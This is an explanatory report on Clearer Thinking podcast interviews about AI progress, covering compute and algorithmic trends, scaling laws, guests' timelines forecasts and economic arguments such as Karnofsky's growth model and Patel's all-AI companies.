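# The Clearer Thinking podcast on AI progress, timelines and transformative AI

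## Which episodes deal with AI progress, and who are the guests?

Clearer Thinking with Spencer Greenberg is a long-form interview podcast. Greenberg, a mathematician who also runs a website of the same name with free tools for reasoning and decision-making, usually talks with one guest at a time about subjects ranging from psychology and economics to mathematics and artificial intelligence (AI). Guests are asked to bring four ideas each, so an episode about AI may spend much of its time on other subjects. One of the episodes discussed below opens with Neanderthals, and another later turns to friendship.

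The show is advertised as weekly. By 16 July 2021 it had reached episode 59, *How can we save the world?* (2021) with the philosopher Toby Ord, so at that rate it started in 2020. On 24 November 2026 the Clearer Thinking feed listed 330 episodes. Those from the year to May 2026 run from 39 minutes to two hours, most of them between an hour and an hour and a half. The show notes are mostly questions, which don't show how the guest answered, but they link to a full transcript where readers can check what a guest said and when.

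In the summer of 2023, some months after ChatGPT brought language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) to public attention, the podcast released four of Greenberg's interviews on AI within twelve weeks. Jim Rutt discussed what the models are doing in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023). The investor Reid Hoffman then argued for developing AI quickly in *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). He said that billions of people have no doctor or no decent school, and that every month's delay in putting a medical assistant and a tutor on their phones harms people. A week later, Connor Leahy appeared in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Leahy had been experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop so that it can set itself sub-goals,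 search the web and act on what it finds. He thought only engineering work separated such systems from dangerous ones. In the last of the four, *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Danny Hernandez quantified the pace of progress.

The next relevant interview came fifteen months later. In *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel imagined companies that are staffed entirely by AIs and can copy them at will. Holden Karnofsky's episode, *The most important century* (2025), followed nearly nine months later. It shares its title with his series of essays and covers why output per researcher falls as a field matures, and whether large numbers of AI systems could speed research up again.

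In 2026 the AI episodes moved towards work and the economy. The journalist Evan Ratliff described his AI "employees" in *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), and the economist Anton Korinek discussed growth and wages in *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026). Two authors came on in the autumn with books to discuss. Garrison Lovely, who had appeared in *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), returned for *The Race to Replace Us With AI*, and Robert Wright appeared in *Why wait for the catastrophe?* Wright argues in his book, *The God Test*, that AI is a threshold on the scale of the whole history of life, according to the summary in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

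| Date | Guest | Position at the time | Question discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | Jim Rutt | Podcast host; former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute | What do language models do when they produce text, and is scale the only difference between one GPT model and the next? |
| 15 June 2023 | Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection; investor at Greylock | Would faster development do more good than harm, and which jobs would shrink? |
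| 22 June 2023 | Connor Leahy | Chief executive and co-founder of Conjecture, an AI safety company | Why might catastrophe come soon? |
| 24 August 2023 | Danny Hernandez | AI researcher, early at OpenAI and Anthropic, by then working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) | How fast are computing power, spending and methods improving? |
| 5 December 2024 | Dwarkesh Patel | Host of the *Dwarkesh Podcast* | What does human evolution suggest about AI, and how would all-AI companies compete? |
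| 28 August 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | Member of technical staff at Anthropic, working on its Responsible Scaling Policy | Can growth continue as discoveries get harder, and could AI researchers change that? |
| 28 February 2026 | Evan Ratliff | Journalist; host of *Shell Game* | Where do AI agents succeed and fail as staff? |
| 10 April 2026 | Anton Korinek | Economics professor, University of Virginia; member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council | What happens to growth and wages if AI can replace labour? |
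| 6 October 2026 | Garrison Lovely | Freelance journalist; author of *Obsolete* | Can AI be both a powerful technology and a financial bubble? |
| 20 November 2026 | Robert Wright | Author; senior fellow at New America | Is there reason to expect a slowdown, and how close is AI to improving itself? |

The last two dates come from the podcast feed, which is a day ahead of the podcast's own pages for several earlier episodes. Greenberg has also recorded AI episodes mainly about danger and control, including *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023) with Darren McKee, *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024) with Kat Woods and *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) with Nate Soares. *Our relationship to chatbots* (2026), with Claire Boine, is about emotional attachment. None of these is mainly about the pace of progress or its economic effect.

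### The terms

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the guests set that level differently. Hernandez defined it as a general system that could do his job, and the job of everyone at his company, at least as well as they could. Fifteen months later, Greenberg suggested to Patel a system that could do pretty much any task as well as 99 percent of people, and Patel agreed. Moments later, Greenberg used a variant in which AI does 99 percent of the things people do better than 99 percent of people.

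These are different tests. The staff of an AI company work mostly at computers, so a system without a body might well pass Hernandez's test. The other test, "pretty much any task", includes nursing, which Hernandez thought was very far from automatable, with its physical work and emotional contact. Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy, so the difference between the tests is large in economic terms. Except when discussing a guest's own definition, this report uses "human-level AI" to mean AI that does the full range of a skilled person's intellectual work at least as well as that person. This definition is closer to Hernandez's test.

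Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hernandez describes a change as big as the one between 1400 and the 1900s, but within five or ten years. Because the definition concerns effects, transformative AI could arrive after human-level AI or before it. Firms might take years to reorganise around a human-level system, and Patel thinks it's reasonable to expect a long learning curve before anybody runs an all-AI company well. Or a narrower system, very good at research and poor at much else, might transform the economy before any machine could do every desk job.

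The other terms describe what goes into a model. Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers until its predictions improve, and training compute is the count of additions, subtractions and multiplications this takes. Developers can raise it by spending more money or by getting more operations for each dollar. They can also find methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines the two:

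effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency

Suppose a developer uses 4 times as many operations as it did for its previous model, and a better method makes each operation 3 times as effective. The old method would have needed 4 × 3 = 12 times as many operations to produce the same model, so effective compute has grown 12-fold. If the developer repeated both gains in each of the next two years, the total growth would be 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728-fold. This is how Hernandez gets enormous totals from trends that look much smaller individually.

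Scaling laws connect these inputs to a result. A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers can measure how badly it predicts. They have found that this error falls along a regular curve as compute, data and model size grow. In its simplest form the curve for compute is

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. With b at 0.05, to take a round figure, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), about 0.89. The error drops by 11 percent. Another tenfold increase takes 11 percent off what remains. Progress is dependable, then, but each further step costs ten times as much as the one before.

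The error L measures how well a model predicts text, and the formula does not show how that translates into skill at law or medicine. When Greenberg pressed him on this gap, Hernandez agreed that the conversion is hard. He said his graphs of prediction error, or of an average over many tests, came out as straight lines, while results on any single test were noisy and much harder to extrapolate.

### How far the interviews count as evidence

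The guests' firmest statements are about their own work. Hernandez helped to measure the trends he describes, and other researchers can repeat the measurements. Ratliff built the voice clones and artificial colleagues he talks about, though his evidence is anecdotal. He also cautions that small changes in a model's instructions can change its behaviour a great deal, so an observer who has not seen them cannot tell how much is "a stage play". That caution applies to most AI demonstrations. Patel is partly reporting other people's beliefs. He came away from his own interviews thinking that the AI leaders Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei expected larger versions of their existing systems to reach human level before long, and that Mark Zuckerberg did not. He reasonably hedged the remark about Zuckerberg, since it is a second-hand impression.

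Forecasts are harder to use because nobody on the show agrees in advance how to score them. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Hernandez gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would reach his bar over "the next ten years or something". A flat 10 percent would score 0.81 if it happened and 0.01 if it did not. But "at least 10 percent" also covers 60 percent, which would score 0.16 or 0.36, and "or something" leaves the deadline vague. A lower bound is enough for Hernandez's argument that the chance was high enough to deserve a great deal of attention, but it cannot show afterwards whether he was a good forecaster.

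Hoffman's forecast has a date but doesn't define what would count as an AI assistant. He recalled writing, the year before, that every professional activity would have one within two to five years, or roughly 2024 to 2027. It is unclear whether a chatbot that can answer a plumber's questions would count. Leahy called danger from AutoGPT's successors "just a matter of time" but disliked giving a concrete scenario because, in his experience, critics find one detail that doesn't work and then reject the whole argument. That is a fair complaint about debates, but it leaves listeners with little to check. Anthony Aguirre, whom Greenberg interviewed in July 2025 about controlling AI, helped build an alternative. According to Clearer Thinking's guest notes, he co-founded Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its questions have written criteria for deciding the outcome, and the site scores the forecasters.

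People who work at AI companies know more than outsiders but are less free to talk about it. When Greenberg asked Hernandez whether developers would run out of text to train on, Hernandez said he thought other bottlenecks were more likely. When pressed, he said a solution would be worth so much that it was hard to speculate about one. He also said that much of the information about spending was private. His confidence on these points may rest on things he couldn't say on air, but listeners can't tell whether it does.

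The ten guests are not a balanced sample either. Five of them have or had a role at an AI company, counting Korinek's advisory seat, and three of those five have ties to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The biographies do not always include these roles. Hoffman's lists LinkedIn, his podcasts and his books, but not Inflection, which he brings up himself. None of the ten argues that AI will do little for economic growth. Korinek summarises the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast to that effect in order to disagree with it, and Greenberg, who had recently used Claude to finish long-postponed side projects, says he struggles to see how the numbers could be so small. Greenberg is still a careful interviewer who restates guests' positions, asks whether he has them right, and raises his own objections.

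Some of the guests also influenced one another. Around 2016 Hernandez was doing forecasting work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation Karnofsky helped run. Karnofsky told him that a forecaster could do the most good by forecasting AI progress. Hernandez offered to work on it two days a week, and Karnofsky persuaded him to do three. A few months later Hernandez did the study of training compute for which he is best known. He says on the podcast that he deferred to Karnofsky more than anyone else on how to do good, and he borrows Karnofsky's phrase about the most important century. Both men later joined Anthropic. Hernandez thinks he and Greenberg first exchanged emails about the same forecasting work. Greenberg had also commented on a draft of Patel's essay on AI firms before the two discussed it. GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, sponsored the Patel episode.

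This affects how much weight to give the guests' agreement, but not the measurements, which can be judged on the data. Hernandez and Karnofsky both treat AI as the most important thing happening this century, but their agreement is closer to one opinion than to two.

An episode's age also matters. Greenberg told Korinek in April 2026 that he had been looking up papers on AI capabilities from 2022 and 2023 and had learned essentially nothing from them. The podcast's 2023 episodes are just as old, so their descriptions of what AI can do are out of date, but some of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

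## How fast is AI advancing, and will the trends continue?

In August 2023, Danny Hernandez told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that a model's exact abilities are hard to forecast, but that chip efficiency, spending and algorithmic progress, which are the inputs to a model, each grow at a steady exponential rate. He expected spending to taper off at some point, but called the other two trends a safe bet for perhaps ten or twenty more years. Those two trends are the main basis for his forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within about a decade.

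### Three trends multiplied together

Most of his figures come from two studies he did at OpenAI. For the first, *AI and compute* (2018), he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, estimated how many operations it had taken to train well-known AI systems. The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It took five or six days to train on two graphics cards, using about 5 × 10^17 operations. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, took 300,000 times as many. Compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Moore's law, the old pattern in which chips double their efficiency every two years, would have produced only 7-fold growth over the same period.

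On the podcast Hernandez split this growth in two. Six years of Moore's law means three doublings, or 8x. Dividing 300,000 by 8 leaves 37,500, which he put down to people spending more money and rounded to 37,000 at one point and 40,000 at another. For better algorithms he added a factor of 44. He didn't state the product on air, but it is

8 × 37,000 × 44 ≈ 13 million, or 8 × 40,000 × 44 ≈ 14 million

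That is nearly double his published total of 7.5 million. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every 16 months, which gives a gain of about 23x over six years. The 44x gain includes a model from 2019. For the period to 2018 they used 25x, and 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million. The slip hardly affects his argument, since 7.5 million works out at 14-fold growth a year and 13 million at 15-fold.

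The label "spending" is a bigger problem, because OpenAI attributed the growth partly to custom chips and mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most results came from training on one to eight chips. So some of the 37,500x growth came from learning to train on many chips in parallel, which a bigger budget alone would not have achieved.

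### How better methods save compute

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress by how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same result. They took open-source image models that came after AlexNet, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. The target was 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses. By 2019, a model called EfficientNet reached it with a 44th of AlexNet's compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations.

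The figure depends on where the comparison starts. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30x. But the method only measures gains made after some system has reached the target accuracy, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved over its predecessors. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time gains can be worth 100x or more, and they think 25x is probably an underestimate. By 2023 Hernandez was citing newer work that put the doubling time at nine to twelve months.

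His most striking example was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He remembered it as a 50x gain in a single year on a translation test, but in his paper the transformer was 61 times as efficient as a system from three years earlier and 9 times as efficient as one from the year before. A ninefold gain in one year is still far above the usual rate. He also mentioned residual connections, a much simpler idea. A deep network passes data through a stack of layers, and a residual connection also sends a layer's input directly to the next layer, so the layer only has to learn a correction to that input.

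Chinchilla, a 2022 study from the AI company DeepMind, showed that much of the field was building models too large and training them too briefly. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text it is trained on, so on a fixed budget, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the original scaling-laws paper, which included an earlier estimate of the right balance. Hernandez estimated that correcting the balance gave a 3x or 4x gain, and noted that it had been wrong for several years. A whole field can evidently miss a large gain, though developers could make this correction only once.

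### From compute to ability

Hernandez compared these multiples to the step from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020), which he estimated at 300 to 600 times the effective compute. The step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT took about two years, and he suggested expecting a jump of the same size every two years "as long as all the exponents are the same".

By his own account they weren't. He said that spending on the largest models had slowed from about 8x a year to between 2x and 4x. With 1.4x a year for chips, and between 1.7x and 2.5x for algorithms (a doubling every 16 or every 9 months), yearly growth in effective compute would be

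- at the low end, 2 × 1.4 × 1.7 ≈ 4.8
- at the high end, 4 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 14

At those rates a jump of 300x to 600x takes between two and four years, so his two-year rhythm was already the optimistic case.

He was more cautious about single tests than about averages. He said researchers kept designing benchmarks they expected to last five or ten years, and models solved them within one or two. One example was the Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Systems of 2016 or 2017 got 70 or 80 percent of them right, and GPT-2 or GPT-3 effectively solved the test. He thought the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples was a more useful sign of general progress. It had grown predictably with scale, and users notice it, because a person who needs ten examples instead of one is tiring to work with.

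Steady progress can also look sudden. Speech recognition improved for years while people still found Dragon, an early dictation program, and the first versions of Siri frustrating. It became good enough to use at about 95 percent accuracy, around the time of Amazon's Alexa. Hernandez thought language models had just crossed a similar threshold, so another jump of the same size would feel much bigger. That seems right about how people react to progress, but it doesn't let us predict the next threshold.

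Jim Rutt was less confident about scale. In his Clearer Thinking episode, released in June 2023, he estimated that each recent GPT model had used about eight times the resources of the one before and was perhaps two to two and a half times as capable. He also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the returns from larger models were starting to flatten. Rutt said an industry cannot keep multiplying by eight "until you turn the whole earth into one large computer". If prices and methods stayed the same, three eightfold increases from a $100 million training run would bring the cost to about $51 billion. But six eightfold increases multiply to 262,144x, close to the growth that Hernandez had measured between 2012 and 2018, though that growth began with two graphics cards.

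### Would returns flatten, or data run out?

Greenberg asked Hernandez about two ways models could stop improving much even as effective compute kept growing. Additional compute might add less useful ability than before, so that GPT-5 felt only slightly better than GPT-4, or developers might run out of internet text to train on.

Hernandez saw no real evidence of diminishing returns in the things people care about. He compared AI with mammals, saying that a mouse is a little interesting, a cat more so, and a human vastly more. He guessed that once an AI system becomes interesting, it should keep getting more so. The analogy is weak because comparing three animals doesn't show how much compute the next step in AI needs.

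He partly agreed about data. Developers were already using close to all of the useful internet, he said, and that supply does run out. He suggested asking whether models have "environments" they can keep learning from. But he thought a stall was more likely to come from Moore's law petering out or investment falling short. Spending was the hardest trend to project. To give a sense of scale, he said a new factory might cost TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, $20 billion to $40 billion. Algorithmic progress also depends on a growing supply of scientists and engineers, and he expected the field to eventually run out of very talented people to recruit. This seems to conflict with his view, minutes earlier, that the algorithmic trend was a safe bet for a decade or two.

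### What has happened since

Training compute long ago stopped growing tenfold each year. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 nine years earlier. Tenfold yearly growth from there would have led to about 10^32. A model just under 10^26 is instead a less than 700-fold increase, or about a doubling each year. This probably understates the trend, because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time and other companies may train bigger models than Anthropic does. Hernandez had already noticed the slowdown in 2023.

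His spending projection can't be scored because developers rarely publish their real costs. He put the most expensive models of 2023 at $20 million to $100 million each, which at 2x to 4x a year gives anything from $160 million to $6.4 billion in 2026. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Stanford and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept rising at the same rate. McCandlish's ceiling suggests that some frontier runs are fairly cheap. In round numbers, if a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. That covers only the run that produces the finished model. It excludes the experimental runs companies pay for beforehand, which Epoch AI also left out when it estimated the cost of training OpenAI's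 released models.

Algorithmic progress has held up better than Hernandez needed it to. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then separated methods from compute with the formula

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its methods. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models the methods stayed the same while compute varied, which let the researchers estimate k at 0.168 on average. Among leading models b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

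e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Hernandez's figures come to between 1.7x and 2.5x a year. The central estimate is much higher, but the range is 1x to 50x, mostly because k differs so much between the three families. The newest family gives 20x, and the older two give 4x and 5x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20x figure but have not found a reason to drop it.

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan can see Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because McCandlish gave only an upper limit, not a figure for each model.

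Prices have fallen faster still. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost had dropped 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Rutt had expected the cost of building models to halve each year, but he was counting only faster chips. Roodman's measure covers the cost of using a model, so it also reflects smaller models and better methods. The price in his best-known example fell much faster than average. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of answering a PhD-level science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

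The capability scale also allows a rough test of the two-year yardstick. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. With k at 0.168, that gap of 1.05 corresponds to about 520 times the effective compute, which is inside Hernandez's range of 300x to 600x. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so by this measure the projection held, though the gain came a few months late. The test is loose because the estimate ranges from 190x to 6,300x between the highest and lowest values of k.

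Returns didn't flatten overall. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Ho and colleagues found the same break with a closely related method, but that method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. Better evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of tasks AI can complete began growing faster later that year.

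Greenberg's worry about flattening was nearly right, however, for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's prediction errors for the first time. GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Over the next two years the error hardly changed, while the models improved a great deal. The figures below are from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

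| Model | Prediction error | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in their error at predicting text. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored lower. So for a while AI kept to Hernandez's schedule through a kind of improvement that his straight-line graphs of prediction error could not have shown. His remark about environments came closer to describing it, since reinforcement learning gives a model something to learn from besides existing text.

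Progress in the first stage, pretraining, then sped up too. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as confirmation that pretraining still produces gains. That is hard to dispute for 2026, but OpenAI measures the error on its own code, so a model trained on more code could improve on this measure without improving equally at everything else. The figures also don't show whether a shortage of text caused the slow years, so Hernandez's ranking of data below the other bottlenecks remains unproven.

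Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the error reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks another burst of advances in this stage could come as soon as 2027. At the 2026 rate, a model at 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months, though less than a year of data is weak evidence of a trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which is consistent with Hernandez's experience with benchmarks.

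In 2023 he said that AI systems were worse at reasoning than at remembering, and gave novel mathematics problems as the example. That was a fair description then, but it is now out of date. By November 2026 OpenAI was reporting groundbreaking results in mathematics, which recall alone can't produce. According to overfeed.news, these results began with a model whose prediction error was about 0.76.

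## When might AI match human researchers, and what would happen next?

Danny Hernandez gave the podcast's clearest forecast of when AI might match people. In August 2023 he told Clearer Thinking there was at least a 10 percent chance, within about ten years, of AI that could do every job at his company. Because 10 percent is a floor, people with very different expectations could agree with it. Suppose the chance were exactly 10 percent in every decade. The odds would reach 50 percent after t years, where

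0.9^(t/10) = 0.5, so t ≈ 66

That would be about 2089. Somebody who was sure that AI would get there by 2027 could also have said "at least 10 percent".

Hernandez thought disputes about what current models could do were mostly unimportant, because people disagreed perhaps 10 or 100 times more about what models would be able to do in a year or two.

On Clearer Thinking, Connor Leahy forecast the pace of AI progress rather than a date. He expected the two years after June 2023 to bring at least as much progress as the two before, and each later pair of years to bring more than the last. That has held up so far, at least on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which shows progress speeding up in 2024. He also thought that within "the next couple of years", either uncontrolled AI agents would kill everyone, or governments would slow the field, or some company would build systems that were safe only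 if operators followed strict rules. More than three years later, the first has not happened, but the other two are vague enough that he could claim to have been right.

Dwarkesh Patel described himself as undecided. Holden Karnofsky said in January 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that AI would more likely than not do all the key tasks of science and technology this century. Adam Russell's Clearer Thinking episode, *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024), is about the camps in the safety debate and what social science could contribute. Its listed topics do not include timing.

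| Guest | When AI matches people | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez | At least a 10% chance within about ten years of 2023 | A change as big as the one from 1400 to the 1900s, in five or ten years |
| Leahy | No date; progress keeps accelerating | Takeoff lasts no more than a few years |
| Patel | Undecided | Many years before anyone runs an efficient all-AI firm |
| Karnofsky | Better than even this century | An even chance of several years' progress in 6 to 12 months |

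### Why Karnofsky thinks growth cannot stay normal

Karnofsky's argument starts with economic history. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, he said the world economy grew by less than 0.1 percent a year for most of history and has grown by more than 2 percent a year since about 1800. Output takes almost 700 years to double at 0.1 percent and 35 years at 2 percent. People treat the faster rate as normal because nobody alive has known anything else.

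But it can't last for long by historical standards. Over 10,000 years, about the age of civilisation, growth of 2 percent a year would multiply output by

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

Our galaxy has fewer than about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support about 10^16 economies the size of today's. A machine-written summary of Karnofsky's Clearer Thinking episode gives a lower figure, hundreds of world economies per atom, which leads to the same conclusion. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that lower figure after about 8,400 years.

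The calculation shows only that growth must slow at some point in the next several thousand years, which would be true even if it faded gently from 2300 onwards. Karnofsky accepts that the long record can be read in opposite ways, since extrapolating the whole trend gives explosive growth but collapse is also possible. In the *most important century ebook*, a collection from his blog Cold Takes, he concludes more modestly that this century is already very unusual, so the claim that transformative AI might arrive in it shouldn't face an especially high burden of proof. That seems fair, but the case for AI itself still has to be made.

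He makes that case by asking why discoveries have become harder. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded a month before his Clearer Thinking episode came out, he gave the example of physics. Galileo could learn something new about nature by rolling balls down a slope, but testing today's basic theory takes a giant collider and years of training. Karnofsky has found the same pattern in novels, music, films and video games, where a new field produces a burst of celebrated work and then output per person falls. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that in some cases output per researcher had dropped to a hundredth or a thousandth of its earlier level, and he thought that was far too large a drop to blame on badly run universities.

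In Karnofsky's rough model, a field's output rises with the number and talent of its researchers and falls with the amount already discovered. Over the past 50 years these effects have nearly cancelled out, with many more researchers producing about the same total output or slightly less. He expects AI to change this because it could add researchers on a scale that no university system has. If a company went from 500 researchers to a million, a 2,000-fold increase, it would make discoveries 20 times as fast as before even if they became 100 times harder.

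Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but makes the next doubling h times as hard. Each doubling then takes h/2 times as long as the one before it. If h is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. If h is 3, they take 18 and 27 months. A larger starting workforce shortens every doubling but doesn't affect whether each one takes more or less time than the last. Nobody knows what h is for research done by AI, and much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about its value.

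### Six to twelve months?

According to the machine-written summary, Karnofsky also guessed that going from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would take 6 to 12 months. He was more cautious when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. Once AIs can compete with human AI researchers mind for mind, he said, there is a 50 percent chance that the next 6 to 12 months bring at least as much progress as the previous several years. He also gave a 50 percent chance of "some kind of godlike superhuman intelligence within a year". Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, a co-founder, though he was more willing than most to present the opposing case on this question.

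The main objection is that adding a million researchers doesn't add any chips, and AI researchers need chips to run experiments and find out what works. If the chips are already busy, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Karnofsky thinks this can't be entirely right, because companies already behave as if talent matters. Meta was making what he called crazy offers to researchers in the summer of 2025, and any AI company would gladly hire a second copy of its best person, even without extra chips. A company with plenty of talent and little compute would also reorganise to find ways to make its systems more efficient without long training runs. This argument is persuasive for the first few hundred copies but is weak evidence about the millionth, since each additional researcher usually adds less as a team grows and its equipment stays the same. Karnofsky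 allows that compute might start to limit progress after some amount of improvement, and he is confident only that AI progress would speed up.

### Would AI stop at human level?

Leahy saw no reason for AI progress to stop. The human brain is limited in size, runs on about 20 watts and has well-known flaws. Computers can be faster and have more memory, and their programs are easy to copy. When Greenberg asked why he expected progress to continue, Leahy replied that anyone who thinks it will stop should explain why. That is a reasonable challenge to someone who is certain it will stop, but even if nobody can find an obstacle, we still don't know how long the remaining work will take.

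Leahy thought AI would not naturally stop at human level, but his company, Conjecture, was trying to build a system that would. The system was meant to solve problems only in the ways people do, so that it could not invent anything the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't have. Greenberg objected that AI is already superhuman in some respects, since a chess program beats everyone and ChatGPT has read more than any person could. Leahy agreed that "no smarter than a human" was a poor description. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that has only just caught up with people at what they do best will be far ahead of them at other things.

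The answer may also matter less than it seems. Greenberg suggested to Patel on Clearer Thinking that AI might get stuck at roughly the level of the most capable people. Even then, he said, a million copies of it could share information more efficiently than human colleagues and run at 10,000 times the speed of a brain. At that speed, a copy would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Patel had no major objection, although he had just cited whether AI could become vastly superhuman as an example of a question that can change a person's whole view of the future.

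### Patel on evolution and companies made of AIs

Patel came to the subject while preparing to interview David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA. He was struck that a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people began to spread some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, when several human species were alive, and that everyone with Eurasian ancestry descends from them. Patel thinks the cause can't have been a large genetic change. Reich favours a cultural explanation, in which most groups lost what they knew when key elders died and this group found a way to keep it. Patel wasn't satisfied, because the obvious way to pass on knowledge is language, which is hundreds of thousands of years old.

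He compares this to what AI researchers call unhobbling, a small change that releases much more of a system's ability. If human history depended on one such change, AI might leap ahead in the same way. But Patel also passed on a counterargument from Quintin Pope, who has written about AI risk. Pope argues that early humans had a huge gain available because each generation kept losing knowledge, whereas AI developers can train every new model on all the old data, so that gain is already used up. He seems right about stored knowledge, though other gains of this kind exist. The move to reasoning models brought a large one, but AI didn't immediately surpass human researchers.

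Patel's more original idea is about companies in which every employee, from the chief executive down, is an AI at least as skilled as a person. He expects such companies to differ from ours as complex cells differ from bacteria, mostly because AI employees can be copied.

A human chief executive sees only a tiny part of what happens in the firm. An AI chief executive could run copies of itself that read every customer complaint and check every piece of code, then merge what they learn back into the original. Good teams could be copied too. Patel's example is the group that started SpaceX, which helped to cut the price of putting a kilogram into orbit about a hundredfold. If such a team were made of AIs, an investor could make 1,000 copies and set each to work on a different hardware problem, such as fusion. Today's best firms can't copy themselves like this, and they eventually lose what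 made them good as their culture decays and their best people leave.

Copying AI workers also favours large firms, which can spread training costs over more copies. If a firm spends $1 billion on extra training for its AI workers, the cost is $100 per copy with 10 million copies, but $100,000 per copy with 10,000. Patel noted that a specialist supplier could spread the same cost over many small customers, which would remove much of the large firms' advantage unless the training depended on a firm's private knowledge. He had no settled view on whether one giant company would dominate.

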